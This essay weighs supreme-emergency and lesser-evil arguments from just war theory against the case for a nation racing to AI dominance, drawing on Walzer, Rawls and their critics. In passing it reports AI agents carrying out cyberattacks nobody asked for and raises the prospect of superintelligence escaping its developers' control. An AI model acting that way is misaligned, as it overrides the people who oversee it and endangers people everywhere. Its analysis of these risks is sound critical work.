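# Supreme emergency and lesser-evil arguments for a nation racing to AI dominance

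## The argument for racing and the just war terms it borrows

The racing argument is that a state may, or must, seek a decisive advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) because a rival would otherwise get it first. Today the state is nearly always the United States and the rival is China. Politicians, strategists and heads of AI companies make the argument, often in a single sentence, and mostly to defend industrial policies such as building more data centres, loosening regulation and tightening limits on chip sales. The form of the argument is much older than AI. Writers on the ethics of war have long disputed whether a community facing a great enough danger may do things to avert it that it would otherwise have no right to do.

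That dispute belongs to just war theory, which concerns when war is permissible and how it may be fought. The American philosopher Michael Walzer holds that a supreme emergency, an imminent and catastrophic danger to a political community, may permit otherwise forbidden acts. Other philosophers defend lesser-evil justification, the claim that infringing someone's rights is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm. Defenders of preventive war would let a state attack now because a rival may become too strong later. People who talk about an AI race seldom name these ideas, but anyone who thinks the danger from China excuses an act that would ordinarily be wrong is relying on one of them, or on something close.

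### The premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI can give whoever first develops it far enough a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A rival state will seek that advantage, and could get it.
3. The rival's dominance would be a catastrophe.
4. Only getting there first prevents it.
5. So measures that would otherwise be wrong become permissible.

The last line is the conclusion, and it does not follow from the other four. Even if they are all true, it is an open question whether a catastrophe on that scale releases anyone from the prohibition on, say, killing civilians. The conclusion also requires a moral principle about when averting a disaster excuses a wrong. The main candidates are supreme emergency, lesser-evil justification and the case for preventive war.

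A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the AI debate with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking, will gain such an advantage. Proponents expect AI systems to take over most AI research. The pace of progress would then depend on how good the best available AI is at research, so the developer with the better AI would improve faster and its small lead would widen. For the lead to widen proportionally, it has to increase the leader's rate of growth; two developers who both double their capability every six months keep the same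 ratio between them. Proponents expect the leader then to use its AI to develop cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, huge coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Eventually it could disarm every opponent quickly and with little harm to itself.

The doctrine also rests on an assumption missing from the numbered list. As Amadori and colleagues point out, its proponents believe that the operators of a superintelligence will be able to control it. Loss of control would mean that AI systems act against their developers' wishes in ways people cannot stop. In that case the race may have no human winner, and building superintelligence first would protect nobody.

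### Who holds which premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that whoever controls superintelligence will "quite possibly have enough power to seize control from pre-superintelligence ..." (quoted in Amadori and colleagues). He thought a lead of "mere months" might be decisive, and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a deal rather than pursue conquest. The United States would promise non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a regime of non-proliferation. Later that year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he hoped democracies could turn superiority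 in AI into "a durable advantage" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The argument reached an official document before the end of 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat that recommendation as a sign that the idea of a race had taken hold in the United States.

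By September 2026 President Donald Trump was making the argument himself. Amodei had just called on the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed. A day later, during Trump's visit to Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). He allowed that there could be guardrails, blamed the warnings on "negative forces", and said winning would help deal with the risks.

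The slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" expresses the premise about decisive advantage, but it doesn't explain how a lead becomes a win or what a Chinese win would do to anyone. The remark about risks adds the claim that victory makes AI easier to manage, which Aschenbrenner's formulation does not need. If that claim is true, moving faster does not reduce safety, and a president who believes it has no trade-off to justify.

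Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put more weight on the benefits of a lead. In May 2026 he called keeping it "of utmost importance" and said the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Yet an episode of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) from the same month opens with a clip of Bessent describing China as "trailing substantially", followed by one in which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". If China is that far behind, it is not about to dominate. Bessent fears losing a lead the United States already has, which makes his argument closer to the reasoning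 behind preventive war than to a claim of present emergency.

The fullest recent statement of the argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. It describes two futures, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead and one in which China is roughly level with them. Anthropic warns of a catastrophe that is political as well as military. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that powerful AI could free them from that need. Anthropic adds that a government controlling a model with a new skill at targeting, or at finding software flaws, could field it "in weeks, not years". Its example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and chain together software vulnerabilities without human help. Had a Chinese laboratory built the equivalent first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first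 use of it against American infrastructure.

On whether China could actually win, Anthropic is more reserved. It puts American models "at least several months" ahead, and attributes the closeness of the gap largely to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American chipmaker Nvidia, and 2 per cent in 2027. If the United States closed the loopholes, Anthropic thinks it could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and would profit from the controls it recommends, so its estimates deserve some caution.)

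Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory", and expects a continuing contest. This is in tension with the premise about decisive advantage. If no lead is conclusive, a country that comes second in 2028 can still recover, and the case for desperate measures is much weaker. But the same paper describes a lead that compounds, with more computing power yielding better algorithms, which yield a durable advantage. A reader could take either passage as the company's real view. In an earlier statement, issued after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic came closer to Aschenbrenner, arguing that democracies must lead so that authoritarian countries do not use AI "to establish global military dominance".

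In his essays of autumn 2026, Amodei argues for both slowing AI development and keeping a lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for. He proposes evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among democracies on the rate of progress, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows, all without giving up the American lead. In a passage quoted by Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, he writes that a Chinese lead would let projects tied to the Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with drones. In the November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He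 also calls for speed limits on AI that improves itself and for holding firm on export controls.

These positions are compatible because, on Bauschard's reading of the September essay, democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China without being overtaken. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. A lead of several months is too short for that delay, but one of 12 to 24 months is roughly enough. Chip controls, which look like a weapon in the race, would therefore also give democracies time to slow down. Trump and Amodei both believe that China must not win, but they draw opposite conclusions about caution.

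Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the reasoning full of gaps. He accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey. The passage he quotes does not support this, since Amodei warns there first that Chinese projects risk misalignment, and then of what they could do "even if they avoid those risks". Bauschard objects more persuasively that different countries may lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or the number of factories that use AI. To matter, a lead would have to give one side a specific capability that the other cannot counter, at scale and for long enough to use it. Trump, Bessent and often Anthropic speak of "the lead", but the racing argument requires a decisive strategic advantage, and the fact that someone is ahead is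 not evidence that AI can deliver one.

### When to fight, how to fight, how to end

Just war theory has three parts. *Jus ad bellum* governs the decision to go to war. Its usual conditions are a just cause (above all defence against attack), a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, an expected good in proportion to the harm, and the failure of every peaceful alternative. *Jus in bello* governs conduct during the fighting. *Jus post bellum* governs how wars end, including what terms victors may impose, whether they may replace a defeated government, and when they must leave.

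The central rule of conduct in war is noncombatant immunity, which forbids deliberate attacks on people who take no part in the fighting. A commander may still bomb an arms depot knowing that some people nearby will die, provided that their deaths are neither the aim nor the means and are not out of proportion to the military gain. The rule forbids bombing a city to break its inhabitants' morale, because the deaths are then the means. Workers who supply an army are a harder case. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer allows attacks on workers in a tank factory while they are at their jobs, but not on workers who produce food, reasoning that soldiers need food as everyone does but need tanks only to fight. An AI laboratory resembles both the tank factory and the food producer. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.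 Other people use the company's models to write code or study for exams.

Traditional just war theory separates the decision to fight from the conduct of the fighting. An army with a good cause owes enemy civilians the same as an army with a bad cause does. This separation is a problem for the racing argument, because the argument's factual premises, that the danger is real and grave, concern only the cause. A grave danger can make it permissible to fight, but not ordinarily by forbidden means. Anyone who wants to justify those means has to argue for an exception, and Walzer's supreme emergency is the most famous one.

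The AI race is not a war. Governments pursue it mostly through trade policy and spending, and nobody has used a superintelligence to attack anyone. Just war terms apply literally only to the most violent measures that someone might defend on grounds of supreme emergency or lesser evil. They apply to milder measures by analogy, as a set of questions about cause, necessity and proportion.

### A ladder of acts

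The phrase "measures that would otherwise be wrong" covers a great deal. Arranged by how directly they attack the rival, the candidates are these:

1. Investing faster. The state spends public money, hurries permits for data centres and power stations, and puts AI to use in its own offices. Governments do this for many industries in peacetime and owe their rivals no apology.
2. Cutting safety work. Companies release models after less testing, or the government drops rules that would slow them. The cost takes the form of a risk to everyone alive, the state's own citizens included.
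3. Denying chips. The state forbids sales to the rival and presses its allies to do the same. This sets back Chinese hospitals and universities along with the Chinese army, but states have wide freedom over what their companies sell to a competitor.
4. Sabotage. Agents corrupt the rival's data, hack its training runs or damage its equipment. Such acts violate another state's sovereignty and may count as a use of force, even if nobody dies.
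5. Bombing data centres. This is an act of war, in China's case against a nuclear power. It kills technicians and guards, and it cuts off whatever else depends on the servers.
6. Subjugating the loser. The winner uses its advantage to stop every other AI programme by threat or by force, which, as Amadori and colleagues note, would cement its dominance permanently.

In the statements above, Trump and Bessent defend the lead and resist rules that might slow it. Anthropic and Amodei support faster adoption and denying chips to rivals, but they oppose cutting safety work, and Anthropic argues that a close race is dangerous partly because it would push companies to make such cuts. None of the four calls for sabotage, bombing or subjugation in these statements. But their premises don't limit the response to export controls. If a rival's dominance really is a catastrophe that only victory can prevent,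 a less scrupulous reader can use the same premises to justify sabotage, bombing or subjugation.

Each act needs its own justification because the acts involve different kinds of wrong. A state that outspends its rival violates no one's rights, whereas a state that bombs a laboratory kills people who may have had no part in any threat. An argument that spending is prudent therefore does not show that killing is justified. The order of the acts is also only a rough guide to how bad they are. Cutting safety work ranks low because it attacks nobody, yet if it led to loss of control, the harm could far exceed that of an air raid.

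The argument from necessity also weakens when milder measures would remove much of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 20 per cent chance of reaching dominance if the United States does nothing more, and that chip controls would cut this to 8 per cent. An official who then proposes air strikes can claim to avert at most the remaining 8 percentage points of risk, and must weigh that against the added risk of nuclear war. If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories keep up mainly through American chips and American models, then closing those channels would remove most of the danger, and the case for violent measures is correspondingly weak. A strategist who thinks the controls will fail has a stronger case for sabotage, but must also explain why sabotage would succeed.

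The argument for every act on the ladder except subjugation appeals to a rival who might win. Subjugation comes after a state has gained a decisive strategic advantage, when the rival has lost and the danger that was supposed to excuse the wrong has passed. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal partly reflects this, since it promises the losers non-interference, though it would also keep them from building their own superintelligence. A winner who wanted to go further would have to argue instead that the loser will catch up unless someone holds it down indefinitely. Such a danger is distant by definition, and a state that accepted it as a reason could never say when it had stopped applying.

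## Walzer's supreme emergency exemption and its critics

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) defines a supreme emergency as a danger that is both imminent and of an "unusual and horrifying kind", such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. A distant danger does not qualify, however grave. In a supreme emergency, Walzer would let leaders set aside noncombatant immunity and order deliberate attacks on civilians if they had no other way of fighting and winning.

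Either condition alone would excuse too much. An army about to lose always faces an imminent danger. The British politician Stanley Baldwin argued in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer answers that people can accept death rather than kill a bystander, and that morality often requires them to. He adds that a defeated country may give up a province, pay an indemnity or see millions of its people murdered. The danger may be imminent in each case, but only a disaster of the last kind could excuse killing the innocent.

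Winston Churchill, who coined the phrase "supreme emergency", first used it for a case that fails this test. In 1939 he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany. The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940, but Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept receiving the ore. Walzer judged that there was no emergency at that point, because Britain hoped for a quick victory and did not yet fear defeat.

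Walzer is less exact about how bad the danger has to be. He says a threat to a single nation would be enough, "though not without hesitation and worry". He admits that he cannot fully explain why a nation may do what an individual may not. Counting lives won't explain it, because large nations would then have more rights than small ones. He settles on the idea that people can live in a world where murders happen, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable.

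His later essay "Emergency Ethics", in *Arguing about War* (2004), gives a fuller reason. A community links the dead, the living and the unborn, and its destruction ends a way of life as well as many lives. Walzer calls what is at stake the community's "ongoingness". Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, compares the two texts and finds four different thresholds in them:

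- the collapse of morality itself;
- an age of barbarism in which many peoples face extermination or slavery;
- the extermination or enslavement of one nation;
- a threat to the "survival and freedom" of one political community.

The fourth could cover any state about to lose its independence, as conquered states usually have. Walzer elsewhere counts life under a puppet government as ordinary defeat, so he probably means something closer to the third. But he also describes forcibly transforming a people's way of life as a form of communal death, and a conqueror can do that without killing most of them.

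### The bombing of German cities

Britain's air war against Germany is Walzer's main case. In June 1940 a directive required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command had orders to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 its orders named built-up areas as the aiming points and ruled out dockyards and aircraft factories. That year Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, proposed working-class districts as the main targets and thought the raids could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

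Part of the reason was that the bombers, which could operate effectively only at night, could hit nothing smaller. Walzer cites a 1941 study, the Butt Report, which found that about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and that one-third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. So only about two in every nine aircraft came that close, and a circle five miles in radius covers nearly 80 square miles. A commander who knew this could not honestly say that he was aiming at a factory and regretted hitting the houses, because the bombs would probably miss the factory.

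Walzer thinks the emergency lasted from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and Bomber Command was the only force Britain could use to strike Germany. He describes the decision to bomb German cities as a wager of a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi triumph. A leader can never be sure that the crime was necessary. But Walzer thinks he must make the wager if he has studied the case, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives, and if his fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving.

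Walzer asks the reader to suppose that without attacks on cities the chance of eventually defeating Germany would have been far smaller. His argument rests on this supposition, which he calls a "morally important fantasy". He knows that officers at the time disagreed. Some wanted the bombers to support ground troops, and others would have postponed the offensive.

Walzer rejects the easier defences of the raids. They were not reprisals meant to make Germany stop, since Churchill publicly scorned any agreement to spare cities. Public anger could not justify them either. In a 1941 opinion poll, about three-quarters of people in rural northern counties that had seen little bombing wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London. Walzer also rejects the idea that German lives counted for less because some of the dead were Nazis. To test this, he imagines Britain deliberately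 destroying residential districts in occupied French cities. That plan would seem much harder to defend, yet French and German civilians have the same immunity.

By July 1942 Churchill himself was writing that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. For Walzer the exemption lapsed there, and the raids should have stopped. Instead they grew. He puts the toll of the whole British campaign at some 300,000 Germans killed, most of them civilians, and another 780,000 seriously injured. By far the greater number of the civilian deaths came after the emergency had passed. Dresden burned in February 1945, when the war was almost won. (Walzer gives about 100,000 dead there, a figure that historians have since cut to roughly 25,000.)

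After 1942 the defenders of the bombing changed their argument. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, said that destroying cities would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer replies that this would not justify the bombing even if it were true. In his view, a supreme emergency is a threat to a community's survival, and nobody may kill civilians to win sooner or with fewer deaths.

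Walzer applies the same test to Hiroshima, after stating the case for the bomb as strongly as he can. American planners feared up to a million further American casualties. The United States had suffered almost 80,000 casualties in the battle for Okinawa, and nearly the whole Japanese garrison of 120,000 had died. A single fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed an estimated 100,000 people. The bomb might seem merciful if it ended all this at once, but Walzer objects that the Americans themselves were threatening the slaughter it would prevent. The British reasoning in 1940 was that Germany would enslave its victims if Britain did not bomb, whereas the American reasoning in 1945 was that the Americans would invade and go on burning cities if they did not use the atomic bomb. They faced that choice because they had demanded unconditional surrender. Walzer sees Japan's rulers as engaged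 in a more ordinary kind of conquest than Hitler's, so the Allies had to defeat them but did not have to overthrow the Japanese state. He concludes that the Americans owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation before using the bomb.

### Could the bombing have averted defeat?

The wager makes sense only if defeat is likely without the raids and the raids make it much less likely. Suppose that Britain had a 60 per cent chance of losing if it spared the cities and a 58 per cent chance if it bombed them. The emergency would be as dire as Walzer says, but the killing would barely reduce the chance of defeat. Walzer writes that the bombing was more justifiable the more certain a German victory looked without it. That addresses the first condition, and he supposes that the second is met.

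Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that the supposition was false. He holds that the danger of 1940–41 ended because the Luftwaffe failed to win control of the skies over Britain, and that the destruction of German cities played no part. Had an invasion force gathered on the French coast, bombing Hamburg would not have weakened it. Nor did the later raids stop German industry, which produced more than three times as much in July 1944 as in February 1942. The raids may have slowed this growth, but they fell far short of what their advocates had promised.

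Hitler shelved his invasion of Britain in September 1940, and the order to aim at city centres came in November, so it is hard to believe Churchill's claim that the abandoned invasion proved the bombing had worked. Orend (2005), in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?*, credits the eventual victory to several years of ordinary operations against Germany's forces and its industrial supply. He also doubts that Britain ever "stood alone". Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the Caribbean colonies were fighting beside it from 1939, and the Channel gave it protection that France had lacked.

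Bellamy also disputes that events forced the choice on Churchill. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, had advocated attacks on enemy morale and industry since the First World War and had built the service around them, though he was unsure they would succeed. A younger officer, John Slessor, told army students in the early 1930s that aircraft would be more useful against supply lines, headquarters and transport. The American air force used that method to great effect before the Normandy landings. If the RAF had prepared for such attacks, the government would have had more options in 1940. Bellamy concludes that twenty years of planning led to the terrible choice Churchill faced.

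Walzer can partly defend his argument by pointing out that leaders must act on what they know, and nobody in 1940 knew how the war would go. This excuses an honest mistake about the odds, but not a failure to ask whether bombing could work. By the end of 1941 the British government had accuracy figures suggesting that its bombers often missed whole cities. The historical case for the early raids is therefore weak. The argument still has force as a thought experiment, since one can imagine a war in which attacking cities really was the only way to stop a power like Nazi Germany, and the philosophical dispute is mostly about that imagined war.

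### Dirty hands

Walzer thinks that leaders who rightly order the killing out of necessity are still murderers, "though in a good cause", and bear real guilt for it. He introduced this idea in a 1973 essay on the problem of dirty hands. A politician who never breaks a moral rule will sometimes fail the people who depend on him, so he ought sometimes to break one, and he is guilty when he does. The 1973 essay allowed this for a range of political wrongs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out, "Emergency Ethics" restricts it sharply. There Walzer permits dirty hands only when the danger is "communal death".

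Walzer does not want such leaders put on trial, and he struggles to say what should happen to them instead. His example is the treatment of Harris, who, unlike other well-known commanders, got no peerage after the war and left for Rhodesia resentful. Walzer sees this snub as a small step towards restoring the rules that the bombing had broken. He admits the example is awkward. Harris took over Bomber Command in February 1942, only months before the emergency ended, so most of what he did was plainly wrong and involved no dilemma. Churchill, who bore the final responsibility, was widely honoured. Walzer would have preferred him to tell the British public about the wrongs done to secure their survival.

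In Walzer's theory, guilt is meant to restrain leaders. If a justified killing left them nothing to answer for, they would find the next one easier, and the public would lose track of when killing stopped being necessary. But it is unclear how much guilt restrains anyone. A realist who thinks a state in danger has no moral limits would drop the same bombs as Walzer's leader, but without remorse, and Bellamy doubts that this difference matters in practice.

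### Deterrence as a standing emergency

Walzer loosens his two conditions considerably when he turns to nuclear weapons. A government that deters attack by threatening to destroy enemy cities intends, in certain circumstances, to kill millions of innocent people. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared this to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer thinks the comparison is misleading because the civilians whom deterrence puts at risk are not restrained or injured and lead normal lives. For him, the wrong lies in the readiness to kill them, which he calls a "commitment to murder".

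Walzer still accepts nuclear deterrence, because a state without the bomb would be at the mercy of any nuclear power willing to threaten it, and no ordinary defence would help. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition," he writes. An emergency that lasts for decades is strange, and the standard Walzer applies to it is far lower than the one he sets for bombing cities. The enemy need not be anything like the Nazis, and he says the case for deterrence does not depend on seeing Stalinism as a great evil. It is enough that a country would lose values central to its life as an independent nation if it surrendered or appeased the enemy.

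Walzer can lower it because a threat kills nobody. He does not permit carrying out the threat. If deterrence failed, retaliation against cities could win nothing and would be "an act of pure destructiveness". So as a precedent for some other standing emergency, his argument about deterrence permits only threats, and only while no better arrangement is practical. He says that mutual disarmament would clearly be preferable, but the two sides can reach it only together, whereas either can build bombs alone.

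### Rawls's version

John Rawls, the most influential American political philosopher of the last century, adopted the exemption near the end of his life. Rawls (1995), in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, holds that Britain could properly bomb Hamburg and Berlin while it was alone and facing Germany's superior might. He ends that period when Russia had clearly beaten off the first German assault, in the autumn of 1941. He allows that someone might choose the summer of 1942 instead, but no date later than the battle of Stalingrad. (Orend reports that Rawls and Walzer both extend the emergency well into 1943. Neither text supports this.)

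Rawls says that he follows Walzer, and Orend complains that he merely "apes" him, but Rawls's reasons differ from Walzer's. Rawls argues that Germany could not be allowed to win because of the place of constitutional democracy in European culture, and because of the peculiar evil of Nazism and what it meant for civilised society. He does not mention Britain's survival as a nation. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he again describes a threat to civilised life everywhere. A small nation facing extermination by its neighbour would qualify under Walzer's test, but it might not under Rawls's unless its destruction endangered decent societies more widely.

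Rawls also asks what sort of peace the enemy would accept. He writes that a democratic people might do better to accept defeat if the victor's terms were moderate, did not humiliate them and left room for a workable political relationship. Hitler offered no one such terms. Rawls thus gives leaders a specific question to answer before claiming the exemption, one that Walzer's conditions do not include.

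Walzer and Rawls agree about Japan. Rawls argues that the United States never faced an extreme crisis, and he rejects the usual reasons for dropping the bomb, which were to shorten the war, save American soldiers, let the Emperor surrender without losing face, and impress the Russians. He says such reasoning "justifies too much, too easily". He thinks an invasion had become unnecessary. The Emperor had told his government in June 1945 to look for a way to end the war, and Rawls thinks the Allies should have tried to negotiate before they burned any Japanese cities.

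The exemption fits awkwardly with Rawls's own theory of justice, which takes from Kant the demand that people be treated as ends. Medina objects in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* that bombers who kill a civilian to weaken a regime use her only as a means. Rawls assumes in his essay that no rights are absolute, which avoids outright contradiction but does not explain why the civilian's rights give way.

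### Why states and nobody else?

Most of Walzer's critics accept that Nazi rule would have been unbearable, but they ask who else could use the same argument. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whose 2004 paper Primoratz quotes at length, asks why states should be allowed to do what other groups may not. Walzer wrote that terrorism by groups without a state can never be justified or excused, partly because it cannot succeed against a totalitarian regime. Yet the only mass killing of civilians he defends is Britain's bombing of a totalitarian regime. An insurgent movement may represent a people in mortal danger as truly as a government does. Coady goes on to ask why, if such a movement may claim the exemption, a huge corporation on which many lives depend or one person in a desperate situation may not.

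Coady argues that the exemption persuades people because it is rare. Extending it more widely would soon permit a good deal of terrorism, while restricting it to states looks like favouritism. He would abolish it for everyone.

Christopher Toner argues that if a community may kill innocent people to escape destruction, then an individual may also do so to escape death. Few people accept that conclusion. A man who grabs a passer-by to shield himself from a gunman does her a terrible wrong, even if he would otherwise die. Toner claims only that this makes the exemption harder to accept, not that it refutes it. He is willing to say that a community must sometimes accept defeat, perhaps even its own destruction.

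Primoratz grants that Walzer is biased towards states and that a stateless people should have the same claim as a recognised country. Walzer himself conceded in a later revision that terrorism by a non-state group might be justified to prevent genocide. But Primoratz sees no reason to extend the claim to companies and individuals, because mass murder is worse than a single murder and a people gives its members a language of memory and hope that no company provides. This reply works well against the corporation but is less convincing against Toner. It explains why the loss of a people is worse than the loss of one person, but Toner asks why the size of the victim's loss should cancel a bystander's right not to be killed.

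### Justified, excused or forbidden

Walzer and Rawls need what Daniel Statman calls a "special permission" to do what morality ordinarily prohibits. A strict utilitarian does not need one, because he already allows any act with the best results, and an absolutist denies that such permissions exist. Only someone who takes the prohibition seriously and still wants an exception has to explain where the permission comes from. The ordinary grounds for killing in war do not supply it. The people of Hamburg were not attacking anyone and had done nothing to give up their rights, and, as Orend notes, deaths in terror bombing are not a mere side effect. The only remaining justification is the size of the disaster averted. That makes Walzer's view a form of threshold deontology, on which moral prohibitions hold until the harm of obeying them passes a very high level.

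Bellamy thinks this amounts to giving up on rights, because Walzer calls civilian immunity a fundamental right and then allows it to be set aside when the civilians' enemies are in enough trouble. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, argues that Walzer is consistent because he never claimed that morality had a single foundation and always gave great weight to political community. Primoratz argues that a theory of rights may take consequences into account without becoming utilitarian. The charge of inconsistency fails, at least in its strong form, because Walzer can say without contradicting himself that a right is very weighty and that something could outweigh it.

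Orend wants to keep the prohibition without condemning those who break it. In a supreme emergency, he says, every option involves a grave wrong. A government must either murder civilians by bombing cities or leave its own people to be murdered. He calls this a moral tragedy and argues that the victims of aggression have an excuse for doing wrong, but no right to do it. He returns to the man who uses a bystander as a shield. Terror may have left him hardly able to choose, and others may decline to punish him without pretending he did right. Orend opposes trials and even the shaming of Harris, but he thinks the country owes the world a full public account afterwards.

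He adds rules of prudence for a government in that position. It should try everything else first, announce its plans publicly, appeal for foreign help, keep revenge out of its motives, and act only if the measure has a reasonable chance of working. These rules are sensible but hard to reconcile with the excuse, because anyone who can follow them is thinking clearly. Primoratz makes this objection using the historical record. Cabinets and military committees debated the bombing of Germany at length, weighing drawbacks and alternatives, and none of their members was acting from animal terror. People who deliberate for months need a justification for what they decide, which duress does not provide.

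The remaining position is that the killing is always forbidden. Walzer's best argument against this position is that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law but may not sacrifice their countrymen. An absolutist can answer that leaders may not sacrifice foreign civilians either. Parkin, a pacifist critic, calls such situations tragic but denies that preventing deaths can justify the large-scale killing of innocent people.

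Bellamy reaches the same prohibition on more practical grounds. He thinks that leaders facing catastrophe can do almost everything they need to while aiming only at military targets. Pilots may fly higher to escape anti-aircraft fire, even though more bombs will then miss their targets, and soldiers in doubt may treat a stranger as a combatant. He would even consider using small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops. He rules out attacks whose purpose is to kill civilians. This answers the complaint that absolutists ask a nation to fight under a severe handicap, but it allows a great many deaths, and he concedes that he cannot prove fewer civilians would die. Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, doubts that so much can depend on intention. He argues that if there are supreme emergencies at all, any situation in which war can be justified ought to count as one, because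 war kills innocent people whether or not anyone aims at them.

Bellamy goes too far when he claims that there are always better alternatives, since the history of one air force cannot establish that. Orend lists peoples who faced real supreme emergencies, among them the Armenians during the First World War, the Jews of Europe and the Tutsis of Rwanda, but he does not show that killing their enemies' civilians would have saved any of them. Bellamy also says it is difficult to recall a single war won by such killing. This damages Walzer's position more than the claim about alternatives does, because even if the danger is as great as Walzer says, the exemption permits nothing unless killing civilians would help avert it.

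Critics also ask who would invoke the exemption. Bellamy points out that Bosnian Serbs in the 1990s could have claimed, on Walzer's terms, that defeat meant massacre and expulsion. He finds the claim implausible, but sees nothing in the doctrine to stop them from making it. Stephen Nathanson, another critic Primoratz discusses, objects to using Walzer's description of Nazism, a threat to "everything decent in our lives", as a test, because frightened people will nearly always think they have met it. Many Americans felt that way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Osama bin Laden's followers probably felt it about the United States. The stricter test of extermination or enslavement is clearer, but Nathanson argues that Britain in 1940 did not meet it, because the British themselves faced neither.

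Primoratz accepts the point about Britain and keeps a narrower exemption. Under what he calls the moral disaster view, killing civilians may be considered only when a people faces extermination or expulsion from its land. He excludes enslavement, because the enslaved may one day be free, and the loss of independence. He regards the bombing of Germany as an atrocity from beginning to end.

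## Whether a rival's lead in AI would be a supreme emergency

Walzer's exemption lifts a prohibition, so a government that claims it for an AI race has to say which prohibition it would break. Noncombatant immunity is not an obvious candidate, because a company that trains a model in Texas attacks nobody, and the officials who sped up its building permits are not trying to kill anyone.

### What wrong does racing do?

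Some philosophers want to add another part to just war theory, *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war. One of them, Harry van der Linden, asks how states should prepare for possible conflicts so that they begin, fight and end any war justly. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), brings the idea to international law, because engineers decide in peacetime much of how armies will fight. He imagines a drone fleet whose engineers made mistakes years before the war. Its software learned to recognise fighters from battles in open country, so over a city it flags people repairing rooftop antennas. It also raises so many alerts that the human supervisors approve fatal strikes without examining them.

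Lubin finds that existing law barely regulates such preparations. The law of war mostly applies only once fighting begins. One exception, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons for legality. The United States has not joined it, and of the 174 states that have, only a handful publicly acknowledge doing the reviews. A state racing to build military AI would therefore break few laws. Lubin also objects mainly to careless design, and that objection does not show that building the technology is wrong in itself.

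Racing more plausibly breaks the rule against exposing people to grave danger without their agreement. If developers lost control of a superintelligence, the dead would include people in Brazil and Kenya who had no say in the race. Suppose racing adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million additional expected deaths. Fear of a competitor does not ordinarily justify risking strangers' lives on that scale.

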